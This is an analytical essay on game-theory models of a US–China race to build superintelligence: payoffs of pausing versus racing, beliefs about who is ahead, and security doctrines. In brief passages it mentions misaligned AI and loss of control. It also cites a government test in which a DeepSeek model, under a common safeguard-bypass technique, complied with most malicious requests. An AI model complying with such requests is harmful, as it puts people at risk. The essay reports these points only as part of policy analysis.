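With the other baseline numbers fixed, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust game when the danger from a lone racer passes 34%. Much of the disagreement between Gan's ranking and Katzke and Futerman's is therefore about whether a country would be safer racing alone than if its rival raced too. It might be, since it could take more care. But if the danger comes mainly from the technology, the rival's pause wouldn't help much.

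The prize for winning may also be smaller than advocates of racing suppose. James Fearon argues in *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution* (in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, 2025) that advanced AI is unlikely to enable a reliable first strike against a well-prepared nuclear power, or a perfect defence against one. If he is right, even a country far ahead in AI could not safely invade its rival. In Gan's formulas, a small enough prize makes pausing the better choice even if the rival races.

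A sceptic would pick the last row of the table. Gan excludes that row by assuming that a pause costs less than development. A government that sees AI spending as an investment in new medicines and faster growth would reject that assumption.

### Four strategic worlds

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when a country would stop developing superintelligence out of self-interest. Their answer depends on four quantities:

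- The capability gap is the front-runner's lead.
- The winner's advantage runs from 0, where losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, where the loser gets nothing.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence uses the value of a safe win as its unit, so a cost of 3 means that a catastrophe is three times as bad as winning is good.
- Technological uncertainty determines how reliably a lead turns into victory.

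A country improves its odds of winning by racing against one that pauses, but if it wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe, compared with no chance if a country that paused wins.

These quantities determine which of four "worlds" the two countries end up in. In Safe Harmony, catastrophe would be so damaging that both pause. In Preemption, both race. In Trust, both pause or both race, depending on what each expects of the other. In Subversion, the front-runner pauses because it is likely to win anyway, while the laggard races because cutting corners is its only real chance of winning.

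The formulas in the paper's appendix give the thresholds between worlds. Two evenly matched countries with a winner's advantage of 1 and uncertainty of 0.1 are in Preemption if the harm from a catastrophe is below about 1.6, in Trust from there to about 8.9, and in Safe Harmony above that. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners on safety then has less effect on who wins. With uncertainty kept at 0.1, reducing the winner's advantage to 0.7 lowers them to about 0.8 and 5.9.

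A large lead can produce Subversion, in which the front-runner pauses and the laggard races. With the original settings, for example, this happens if the front-runner would win nine times out of ten at equal speed and the harm from a catastrophe is between about 1.0 and 3.7. This makes a deal harder because the laggard has less to lose from the race and less reason to stop.

Roussel and colleagues base the 15% on surveys in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of disastrous outcomes from advanced AI in general. But their model depends on how much of that danger a pause would remove, and they assume it would remove all of it.

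The model also assumes that if both countries pause, each has the same chance of winning as if both had raced, and the prize is worth just as much when it comes later. Both countries therefore prefer a joint pause to a joint race in all four worlds, so Deadlock, in which both would prefer the joint race, can't occur, however small the danger. With evenly matched countries, a winner's advantage of 1 and a loss of 1 from catastrophe, the pause is worth 0.50 to each and the race 0.275. They still race because they are in Preemption, which here is a prisoner's dilemma.

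### When delay has a price

Abraham and colleagues first build a model with the same feature. Two countries are trying to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. Each chooses either a normal pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. Developing AGI first is worth *A*, and developing it second is worth *B*. If either country accelerates, both suffer a loss of *c*. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates develops AGI first with probability *x*, which is below one half.

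Accelerating against a slower rival therefore adds (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) to a country's expected prize. If this gain is more than the shared loss *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and if it is less, they are in a trust game. With *A* at 10, *B* at 4 and *x* at 0.3, the gain is 1.2, so a shared loss of 1 gives a prisoner's dilemma and a shared loss of 2 gives a trust game. In both games, each country's expected payoff is higher by *c* if both hold back than if both accelerate.

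Their second model adds the income that countries earn from ordinary AI progress before AGI arrives, which makes deadlock possible. Suppose each round has a 90% chance of passing without AGI, so that an average of nine rounds pass before it arrives. If joint acceleration earns each country 0.3 more per round than joint restraint, then under restraint each gives up 2.7 in income to avoid a shared loss of 2. Both countries would then rather accelerate. Abraham and colleagues concentrate on the opposite case, where joint restraint earns more before AGI, and show that countries can then sustain cooperation if each round is likely enough to pass without AGI.

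*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-maximising firms for which delay is costly from the beginning. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Each firm chooses its speed of development at every moment, up to a maximum of 1. A safety threshold, which represents safety research and institutional readiness, rises at a fixed speed *g*. Whenever the more capable firm is above the threshold, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits.

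A firm's profit grows at rate *α* as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate *β* as its rival's does, with *α* larger than *β*. If both race, their profits grow at *α* − *β*. If both keep pace with the safety threshold, their profits grow at only *g*(*α* − *β*), but there is no danger. Pacing therefore lowers their profit growth by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*).

The results depend on the hazard of racing, which Fudenberg and Koh express as the constant rate of disaster that would do equal damage to a racing firm's expected profits:

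- Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), racing is an equilibrium (neither firm gains by changing course alone) and permanent pacing is not.
- From there up to (1 − *g*)*α*, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- Above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not, because even a leader whose rival never slows down gains by slowing for a while.

In one example, *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *g* is 0.5, so the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, joint pacing is worth 0.40 times current profit to each firm, and joint racing about 0.34 times. At a hazard of 0.3, joint racing is worth about 0.43 times current profit, so both firms prefer it and the low-hazard region is a deadlock. Because this model allows deadlock and identifies when it occurs, it tests whether a zone exists better than the models that rule deadlock out.

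Replacing the firms with governments changes the results. A government that counts deaths as well as lost income has more to fear from disaster, which favours pacing. Military rivalry increases *β*, the harm that a rival's progress does. That lowers the first cutoff but doesn't change the second, so there are more cases in which both countries would prefer to pace but might race anyway. If AI also brings a country larger gains of its own, *α* rises, and so does the amount of danger needed to make pacing worthwhile.

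Fudenberg and Koh also find that faster progress on safety favours pacing. It makes racing somewhat safer, but it also reduces the growth lost by waiting for safety to catch up, and the second effect is at least as large. This somewhat eases the worry that separate national safety work could shrink the zone by making the race less frightening. But if capability is already far above the safety threshold, the leader keeps racing even under their pacing strategy, because the wait would be long and existing systems would remain dangerous throughout it. A government that thought safety research was hopelessly behind might reason the same way.

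### Would a pause make the world safer?

A pause can also fail to make AI safe enough to justify pausing. Gan simulates AI development separately from the payoff formulas, using an assumption from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that full-speed development by one country carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. In the simulation, the global chance is 80% if both countries race. A joint pause with continued safety research lowers it to 27% if the pause lasts 12 months and to 7% if it lasts 24 months.

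These figures assume that the first country to finish ends the danger from both programmes, for instance by using its AI defensively. If the lagging country also finishes its programme, the chance of catastrophe is 79% even with the 24-month pause. Much of the remaining danger comes from that country's weaker safety work, because the simulation assumes it learns about safety at half the leader's rate. In that case, a pause would help much only if its terms covered safety research and what happens when development resumes.

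In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps questions whether slower development is safer. She thinks the main danger is a long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives, when governments are unsure what their rivals have and may miscalculate. A faster and more open race would shorten that period. Miles Brundage argues the reverse in the same collection, because competition already pushes companies to cut corners on safety and security, and the consequences will get worse as AI improves. Kreps's argument is strongest against a slowdown in which each side keeps its work secret. A pause with inspections would lengthen the wait for AGI, but it would also reduce the uncertainty that makes the wait dangerous.

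Most of these models leave out the dangers of racing that build up over time, such as misuse, misaligned AI (systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend) and the spread of the technology to others. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the contest between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma in which each can sabotage the other. Cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but both choose sabotage. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or pre-emptive strikes to the model makes the competition worse. When the paper adds the dangers that build up over time, it finds conditions under which the two countries could cooperate.

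Root's two countries would both gain from a deal even without those dangers, because sabotage wastes wealth. The added dangers change whether they could stick to one. The possibility of sabotage also makes having no deal less valuable, so a government that compares a pause with an undisturbed race sets its reservation value too high.

### How much danger the case for restraint needs

In each of the models, both countries do better by pausing if a race creates enough danger for both and a pause removes enough of it. Most sceptics would accept this, but they argue that a government may not believe in the danger, or may regard delay as a large loss. The models can't settle either point, because the chance of catastrophe and the payoffs are assumptions chosen in advance.

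A country can still work out how much delay its beliefs about the danger would justify. Suppose a pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from *p*₂ to *p*₀ but takes away some fraction of what the country would enjoy if it survives. Leaving development costs aside, the pause is worthwhile if that fraction is below (*p*₂ − *p*₀)/(1 − *p*₀). In Gan's baseline, the danger falls from 40% to 10%, so a country should be willing to give up as much as a third. In the figures used by Roussel and colleagues, it falls from 15% to zero, so the limit is 15%. A government that thinks a pause would lower the danger from 3% to 1% should give up at most about 2%.

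Suppose a halt would delay the benefits of AI by two years, and that those benefits make up half of what a country values about its future. If its government discounts the future at 5% a year, the delay reduces the total value by about 5%. That loss is acceptable if the danger is 15%, but not if it is 3%. A leader who discounts at 20% a year, perhaps because an election is near, would put the loss at about 15% and be nearly indifferent to a halt even at the higher danger. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the four-year American presidential cycle can favour short-term choices over the country's long-term interest.

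They also argue that governments increasingly believe in the danger. Their evidence includes a declaration raising concerns about catastrophic risks, which 28 countries signed at the 2023 AI safety summit in Britain, and the safety institutes that several governments set up afterwards. But signing a declaration and funding an institute are far smaller commitments than stopping frontier development. A government that saw a 3% chance of catastrophe might reasonably do both and still refuse to halt development.

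The sceptic's case against a halt may therefore be sound. But a sceptical government should accept a limit on only the riskiest training runs if that limit gives up 1% of the benefits of survival and still lowers the danger from 3% to 1%.

The two governments may also estimate the risk differently, although Abraham and colleagues and Roussel and colleagues both assume that they agree on it. Suppose Washington thinks a two-year halt would lower the risk from 3% to 1%, Beijing thinks it would lower it from 15% to zero, and both expect the delay to lose them 5% of the value they place on survival. Washington would then expect a net loss of about 3% of that value, and Beijing a net gain of about 10%. The halt alone lies outside the zone, but Beijing would have reason to offer a side payment to bring it inside. If the estimates were reversed, Washington would have reason to offer one.

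## Beliefs about who is ahead

Two states that are each certain of winning a war will find no split of the stakes that suits both, as Fearon's $100 example showed. The historian Geoffrey Blainey used this problem to explain war in *The Causes of War* (1973), arguing that wars usually begin when two countries disagree about their relative strength and end once the fighting has brought them to agree. The starting condition, in which both sides expect to do well but can't both be right, is known as mutual optimism. In talks about AI, mutual optimism would raise both sides' reservation values, which together could exceed what any deal can deliver.

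A confident government learns something when it sees that its rival is eager to compete, because the rival presumably has its own reasons for confidence. In *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007), Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay proved that rational states with the same starting beliefs would not fight out of mutual optimism alone if either could insist on a settlement. Neither country can insist on a settlement in AI, since the other can keep building, so the result doesn't rule out a race between two optimistic countries. But it suggests that Washington should treat Beijing's eagerness to race as some evidence about Beijing's chances, and vice versa.

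### How much optimism a deal can absorb

Gan's payoff formulas can show how much optimism it takes to remove a zone. The values here are invented for illustration. As before, survival is worth 1, strategic control is worth 4, racing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, pausing subtracts 0.2, and a joint pause carries a 10% chance of catastrophe. The example also assumes that the deal can divide control in any proportion, perhaps by allowing one country more compute than the other.

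A country that gets a share *k* of control under the deal values the pause at 0.9 × (1 + 4*k*) − 0.2 = 0.7 + 3.6*k*. If racing carries a 12% chance of catastrophe and each country expects to end up with 70% of the control, each values the race at 0.88 × (1 + 4 × 0.7) − 0.8 = 2.544. To prefer the pause, each needs a share of at least (2.544 − 0.7) / 3.6, or 51.2%. Together they need 102.4%, so no division of control would make both prefer the pause. At this level of danger, that happens whenever the two expected shares add up to more than 137.5%, whereas accurate expectations would add up to 100%.

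If racing carries a 40% chance of catastrophe instead, a country that expects 70% of the control values the race at only 1.48 and will accept an agreement that gives it about 22%. Even if each country were certain of taking all the control, each would settle for about 42%, for a total of about 83%. The bargaining zone would disappear only if the shares the two countries expect added up to more than 225%, and they can't exceed 200%.

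| Chance of catastrophe in a race | Highest sum of expected shares that leaves a zone | The same, if pausing saves no development costs |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 1.375 | 1.03 |
| 20% | 1.56 | 1.19 |
| 30% | 1.86 | 1.43 |
| 40% | 2 (no optimism is enough to remove it) | 1.75 |

The right-hand column shows the results if, as a sceptic might argue, AI spending is a good investment and a pause therefore saves nothing. At 12%, almost any excess optimism then rules out an agreement that benefits both countries.

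With the values in the middle column, optimism rules out a deal only where governments think racing is fairly safe. The exception is a government that cares about little besides control. At a 40% chance of catastrophe, a deal is possible only if the two governments' expected shares of control add up to no more than 1.5 + 3/*Z*, where *Z* is the value of control. The shares can't add up to more than 2, so optimism can rule out a deal only if control is worth more than 6. If control were worth 20, the limit would be 1.65, and two governments that each expected an 85% share would have no deal.

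An agreement is also easier to reach if only one of the two governments is worried. Suppose control is again valued at 4, and one government puts the danger of racing at 12% while the other puts it at 40%. Even if each expected to get as much as 86% of the control by racing, some deals would still be acceptable to both, because the worried government would accept a small share.

The terms of real agreements are coarser than this. If the only deal on offer were an even split and the danger were 12%, the deal would fail once either country expected more than about 69%.

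### The gap in late 2026

Most measurements of the real gap compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service. The best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes each open-weight model's score on a common index and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, up from 64 when its weights were released on 4 November. The lag grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears, so a measurement taken just after a Chinese release makes the gap look smaller than it usually is. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

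The lag is longer in cybersecurity, which matters more to a defence ministry than general ability does. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compares GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, with the closed frontier on Epoch AI's index of hacking skill. Britain's AI Security Institute tested slightly older Chinese models and, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, reports a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

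The measured gap also depends on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on those with public questions and by eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the larger figure may be more accurate.

The American advantage is far bigger in chips. Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, makes fewer of them than Nvidia, and each is less powerful. Somala and Bye (2026) combine these two differences in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* and find that Huawei produces roughly 25 times less computing power. They think Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030, largely because of US export controls. Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* to study a Huawei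 data centre in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China. They estimate that it has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, and will stay far behind until at least 2028.

But a count of chips in China leaves out those that Chinese companies rent abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian-language article drawing on the *South China Morning Post*, puts China's remote access to foreign computing power at the equivalent of 1 million Nvidia H100 chips in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. That forecast may already be out of date. Parekh's *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (2026) reports that Washington and the American laboratories moved in November to block smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). Parekh, a technology commentator,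 sees the American lead growing from between three and six months to nine months. Raschka's count, taken only days later, puts it at three months.

None of these figures covers models that companies have finished but not released. Raschka warns that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. This applies to both countries, since Chinese companies also seem to be moving towards keeping their best models private. Each government can learn more about its own country's hidden models than about its rival's, which makes mutual optimism likely. Suppose the public gap is three months. American officials know of an unreleased American model three months better than any public model, assume that China has released its best, and conclude that they are six months ahead. Chinese officials know of an unreleased Chinese model two months better than Kimi, make the same assumption about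 the Americans, and conclude that they are one month behind. Both sides started from true information, but their estimates are five months apart. Public releases help show both sides where they stand, as battles do in Blainey's account, but only for the models that companies choose to release.

The length of a lead in months is also a poor measure of power. In a test described by Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It identified the flaws from fixes that had not yet reached users. If a model half a year behind can do that, the leader may find it hard to use its lead to control others.

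### What the two sides say they believe

American officials say openly that the United States is ahead. During the Beijing summit in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Bessent described the Chinese as "substantially behind us" but with a very advanced AI industry (The Sun Daily, *US and China discuss AI guardrails in Beijing talks*, 2026). In the same interview, he called keeping the lead "of utmost importance" and said it was the reason Beijing was interested in guardrails at all. He did not think there would be any talks if China were leading (Lawder, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, 2026). A month later, he said America's biggest risk on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026).

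Bessent may be right about which country wants to talk, because a follower that expects a small share of control has a low reservation value and so more reason to negotiate. But it doesn't follow that a bargaining zone exists only while America leads. If the two countries swapped positions and expectations, the United States would have more reason to negotiate. The zone would move in China's favour but be just as wide, provided the two countries valued control and feared catastrophe equally.

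Chinese views are harder to establish, and much of what is available in English is relayed by interested parties. Anthropic's *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership* (2026) reports that executives at top Chinese laboratories worry about falling further behind for lack of chips. One executive at a large Chinese cloud company called the effect of supplying restricted American chips "huge, really huge". After Anthropic gave selected partners its Mythos Preview model, which is unusually good at finding software flaws, a Chinese security analyst wrote that China was still sharpening swords while the other side had mounted an automatic Gatling gun. Anthropic competes with these laboratories and wants tighter export controls, so it had reason to choose quotations like these. It also says that the Chinese voices calling the controls futile are mostly officials and state media, who would like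 the controls lifted. Executives who complain of a chip shortage might also have a motive, such as seeking subsidies.

With these caveats, there seems to be little mutual optimism about the present, since Bessent and the Chinese executives agree that America is ahead. The two sides could still disagree about the future, which matters just as much because the share in Gan's formulas is the one a country expects when the race is over. Anthropic thinks that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they act now, and that people may look back on 2026 as the year America broke away. A Chinese official could point instead to electricity. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, suggest that China's huge build-out of power plants could help it narrow the gap. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from the AI models newsletter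 Interconnects, considers it too simple to say that China is bound to catch up, and sees the long-term course as depending more on economics than on ability.

Two governments could agree about who is ahead today and still be too optimistic about the future to sign an agreement. Washington might expect its lead to grow and put its eventual share at 85%, while Beijing expects power plants and domestically made chips to move it slightly ahead and puts its own share at 55%. Those shares add up to 140%. If the danger is 12%, that is just enough to rule out any agreement both would accept, though neither government looks deluded.

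### The leader's objection and the follower's

An American official might object that any limit gives away the country's lead. Anthropic argues that this lead could be very valuable, because it expects the political system that builds the most capable AI to shape the rules for everyone. It fears that the Chinese Communist Party would use such AI for automated repression and military advantage. It also expects a lead to grow, because more compute allows more experiments, which yield better algorithms, and because AI increasingly helps to build its successors. A pause would interrupt this process just when it favours America. Anthropic adds that a close race would push companies to skimp on safety, so it thinks a large lead would make AI safer as well as give America more power. It supports talking to Chinese experts about safety, but thinks these talks have the best prospects when America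 has a large advantage.

How much of its lead the United States would lose under a limit depends on the limit's design. A ceiling set above China's present level would let Chinese companies reach it while American companies waited, and the lead would disappear. If both countries stopped where they are, the gap would stay the same. In Gan's simulation, a follower that starts six months behind takes 12 months to catch a leader that stops alone, but doesn't catch up if both stop. Catching up takes that long because about 81% of the follower's early progress comes from the leader's ideas spreading, and there is less to copy as the gap closes.

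A deal that benefits both countries can also be lopsided. Suppose racing carries a 12% risk of disaster, and the leader expects to get 80% of the control by racing while the follower expects 30%. Both would accept a deal that gave the leader between 61% and 88% of the control, but the leader would reject an even split.

The value of a lead also depends on how long it would last without a deal. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that AI capabilities spread too fast for anyone to keep an advantage, and cites a performance gap between American and Chinese systems that fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Abiri is arguing against dropping safety rules in order to win, but the same reasoning applies to an agreement, since a country sacrifices little by giving up a lead it is about to lose. Anthropic would answer that China kept up through smuggling, loopholes and distillation,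 and that the gap will widen once these stop. The measures of November 2026 will test that claim, although the result won't be clear until a few more rounds of Chinese models have been released.

Neither reply will persuade a government that thinks its lead is about to become decisive and that the final stage of the race is safe. If that government were certain of winning and put the danger at 12%, it would demand 81% of the control. A follower would accept the remaining 19% only if it expected no more than about 38% from racing.

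The country that is behind objects that a limit would make its inferiority permanent. India refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on similar grounds, because the treaty let five states keep their weapons and forbade everyone else to acquire any. China would be accepting a freeze while it had a fraction of America's compute and its models were some months behind. America could also run more copies of its existing models, and would be better placed to advance quickly when the freeze ended.

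Beijing should compare an agreement with where the race would otherwise leave it, not with parity. If the executives Anthropic cites are right, China would fall further behind, so freezing the gap at a few months would be an improvement. The terms can also compensate China for being behind, by restricting the United States more heavily or by giving China access to older American models. This is less persuasive if Beijing thinks it is about to catch up, because it would then prefer to wait and sign as an equal. But waiting is risky, since Gan finds that the more alike two rivals are, the less time each has to respond to a secret advance.

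A freeze that preserved the American lead would also preserve China's deficit, so the argument that appeals to Washington could put off Beijing. Both governments can accept the same freeze only if each expects to do worse by continuing the race, either because the danger is high or because the follower is realistic about its chances of catching up.

### Is Beijing racing for superintelligence?

All of this assumes that China is trying to win the contest American officials have in mind, and people who study China's policy disagree about whether it is. China's national AI plan of 2017 set the goal of becoming the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Abiri quotes OpenAI's warning to the US government of a Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Anthropic points to the tens of billions of dollars Beijing has put into AI and semiconductors, and to Chinese military strategists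 who see AI as the way to surpass American forces. Some Chinese companies certainly have ambitious goals. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has named artificial general intelligence as the company's goal.

A country can want to lead in AI without racing to build superintelligence. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) disputes the claim that the United States and China are in such a race. The Chinese government's AI+ Initiative, launched in August 2025, focuses on getting AI into industry, public services and daily life, and sets targets for how widely people use AI agents and smart devices. Anthropic acknowledges this focus, along with Beijing's interest in robots, and thinks China could get ahead by adopting slightly weaker models faster.

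Spending on chips can't settle whether China is racing to build frontier AI, because the same chips can both train large models and run them. According to Cottier and Bye, Huawei's documents indicate that the Inner Mongolia site has servers designed for each purpose. If China pooled most of its best chips for one enormous training run, that would be better evidence of a race. Beijing's aims could also change. If it cared mainly about using AI in factories in 2025, it may have reconsidered after seeing what Mythos Preview could do to software.

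If Beijing is racing for superintelligence, the earlier calculation applies, and whether both sides could gain from an agreement depends on how dangerous the two governments think the race is and how optimistic they are about winning it. If Beijing mainly wants AI to be widely used, it would lose less from a limit on frontier training, since its companies could keep deploying existing models. It might still object to losing the better American models it expected to copy later. If it thinks superintelligence is remote, it will see little danger in the race and won't give up much to stop it.

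If China weren't racing, the United States would also expect a different outcome without a deal, an advance with no serious rival instead of a race between two countries. In Gan's baseline, advancing alone is worth 3.2, so the United States would insist on at least 69% of the control under a joint pause. China would accept any share, because even a pause that gave it no control would be worth 0.7, compared with 0.6 for waiting while the United States advanced. Many splits would be acceptable to both countries, but the United States would reject an even one.

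If China is also racing, having no deal is worth only 1.0 to the United States under the same formulas, so an even split is easily acceptable. If the race is as dangerous as Gan's baseline assumes, China's participation makes a joint pause more attractive to Washington, although American politicians usually cite it as a reason to reject limits.

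## Security doctrines and the fear of the other side's gains

In the analysis so far, each country judges a deal only by its own results. A defence ministry also asks what the rival would gain. Relative gains are a country's gains measured against its rival's rather than against its own starting point. A government that cares about relative gains may refuse a deal that would make its country safer and richer, because the deal would help its rival more.

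### Counting the rival's gain as a loss

Political scientists have argued about relative gains at least since Joseph Grieco's *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), which defended the view that worries about them keep states from cooperating. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, examines a formula that Grieco proposed:

value of a deal = own gain − *k* × (rival's gain − own gain)

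The weight *k* measures how much the gap between the two gains matters to a state. In Lieshout's example, a deal would bring one state 25 and the other 60, and *k* is 0.7. The table shows the same deal with different values of *k*.

| Weight on the gap (*k*) | Value to the state that gains 25 | Value to the state that gains 60 | Does the first state accept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 60 | Yes |
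| 0.7 | 0.5 | 84.5 | Barely |
| 1 | −10 | 95 | No |
| Only the gap matters | −35 | 35 | No |

In the last row the two values add up to zero, as they would for any other terms. Terms that please one state displease the other by the same amount, and terms that help both equally leave both indifferent. If two states care only about their position relative to each other, they therefore cannot both prefer a deal to no deal. But such states would also be indifferent to a catastrophe that destroyed them both, since it would leave no gap between them, and it is hard to believe that any real government thinks this way.

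If the states also care about their own gains, they can still agree to some deals. When *k* is 1, a state accepts any deal that brings it at least half as much as its rival, and when *k* is 4, at least 80% as much. Side payments are unusually effective because they raise one side's gain and lower the other's. When *k* is 1, moving just 4 units from the second state to the first would lead the first to accept the deal it refuses in the table.

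Lieshout objects that Grieco neglects what would happen without a deal. A state may dislike an ally gaining more than it does and still join the alliance if the alternative is destruction. For AI, the gap under an agreement should be compared with the gap a race would produce. If each government expected the other to pull ahead in a race, both would want to freeze the gap, even if the gap were all they cared about.

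A concern for relative gains also makes cheating more tempting. In the version of Gan's model where a lone racer is in as much danger as two, restraint is worth 2.5 to each country, while breakout is worth 2.2 to the cheater and 0.4 to its rival, so neither has a reason to cheat. But a country that gives the gap a weight of more than about 0.17 would prefer breakout, because it also values its 1.8 lead. Joint restraint is still better than a joint race, since neither produces a gap, so the zone still exists but less of it is enforceable. *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (Snidal, 1991) finds that relative gains hinder cooperation between two competitors but matter much less when there are more. Frontier AI is close to the two-competitor case.

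### The security dilemma

Two states can fail to cooperate even when neither wishes the other harm. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, points out that many of the things a state does to protect itself make other states less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a strong navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could cut off Germany's trade and seize its colonies. British leaders saw the threat from a larger German fleet but often overlooked the threat their own fleet posed to Germany. Similarly, an American model that finds software flaws can protect American banks and also give American spies a way into Chinese networks.

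Jervis argues that the security dilemma is worst when a state would suffer badly if it cooperated and its rival did not. A state can wait to see what its rival does only if it could survive being cheated. Otherwise, it has to act on the first ambiguous sign. The most extreme harm is the loss of sovereignty, which states fear more when their ideologies are far apart.

Governments can also overlook mutual restraint. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memo about building a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author compared what would happen if only Britain built one, only Russia did, or both did, and he favoured building. He never considered the case in which neither built. Arguments for racing to build AI often omit the same possibility.

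### Washington's aim

In the foreword to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), subtitled "Winning the Race", President Trump calls achieving "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. The administration's *AI Action Plan* website gives as a reason that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and reap economic and security benefits.

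Dominance is a relative aim, since two countries can't both dominate. A freeze that kept America ahead might serve that aim well. But a China that stayed a few months behind could still challenge the United States, so an official who took the word "unchallenged" in the foreword literally would reject a freeze at today's gap.

American policy also suggests that Washington gives the gap with China some weight. Export controls cost American companies sales, and the government accepts that loss to hold China back. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) notes that the November 2026 move against rented chips even restricted several other countries.

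Trump described the current US position on AI regulation to Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation", while Business Standard's headline has "robust" instead of "globalist". The difference matters because a deal between two governments need not be globalist but would have to be fairly robust to be worth signing. In Hürriyet's version, Trump also opposed "anything to control and stifle" the technology, which could cover a bilateral limit too. He conceded that AI has "some bad elements" that need careful management.

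### Beijing's aim

China's leader sounds more willing to accept controls. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), a speech he gave in Shanghai in July as China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization, Xi asked governments to keep AI "always under human control" and to "forestall loss of control". He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

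Xi compared AI to a fine horse that should gallop with both speed and stability, and did not call for a slowdown. He urged countries to encourage open-source development and to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", which sounds like a reference to American export controls. The speech was partly a bid for influence, since he promised developing countries 5,000 training places and offered 30 countries an AI weather-warning system. It is better evidence of how Beijing wants to be seen than of what agreement it would sign.

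Xi's speech left out the security of Communist Party rule, but the National Security Law of 2015 makes political security the foundation of national security and commits the state to upholding the party's leadership. China's 2023 rules for generative AI forbid content that incites people to subvert state power. So when Beijing talks about keeping AI under human control, it probably also has in mind the party's control over the AI content Chinese citizens see. A government with that concern might welcome some limits on systems it can't predict, but it would be less willing to give foreign inspectors access to them.

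Xi also said nothing about military uses. China's 2019 defence white paper described intelligent warfare as on the horizon, and the armed forces call their programme "intelligentization". According to Anthropic, they are buying commercial Chinese systems, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support cyberattacks. Anthropic is again an interested party, but the claim is probably true, since the American military also buys AI from commercial developers.

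### Shared dangers and opposed systems

The two doctrines overlap most clearly on loss of control. In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) see Trump's remark in early 2025 about AI becoming "the rabbit that gets away" as a sign that he recognises the danger. They also argue that his preference for deals over defending a liberal world order could make a narrow agreement with Beijing easier.

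Neither government wants terrorists or criminals to have powerful AI. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon compares this with the nuclear age, when Washington and Moscow came to share an interest in keeping the bomb from spreading. But he expects AI to be much harder to contain, because the same biological research can lead to cures or weapons.

Even a rule against releasing dangerous models openly would fall mainly on China, whose companies often release open-weight models and whose president promotes open source as a policy. Anthropic cites a US government test in which one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American reference models.

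The doctrines conflict over how one side's lead in AI would affect the other's political system. Anthropic fears that AI will let authoritarian governments rule without relying on human enforcers, and that a Chinese lead would spread this kind of rule abroad. Brundage and Werner describe the reverse fear, that Chinese leaders could come to see American AI as a threat to party rule, for example because Washington used it to stir up dissent. Those leaders might then speed up plans to invade Taiwan or merge China's AI companies into a single national project. As of April 2025, Brundage and Werner did not think Beijing saw AI this way yet.

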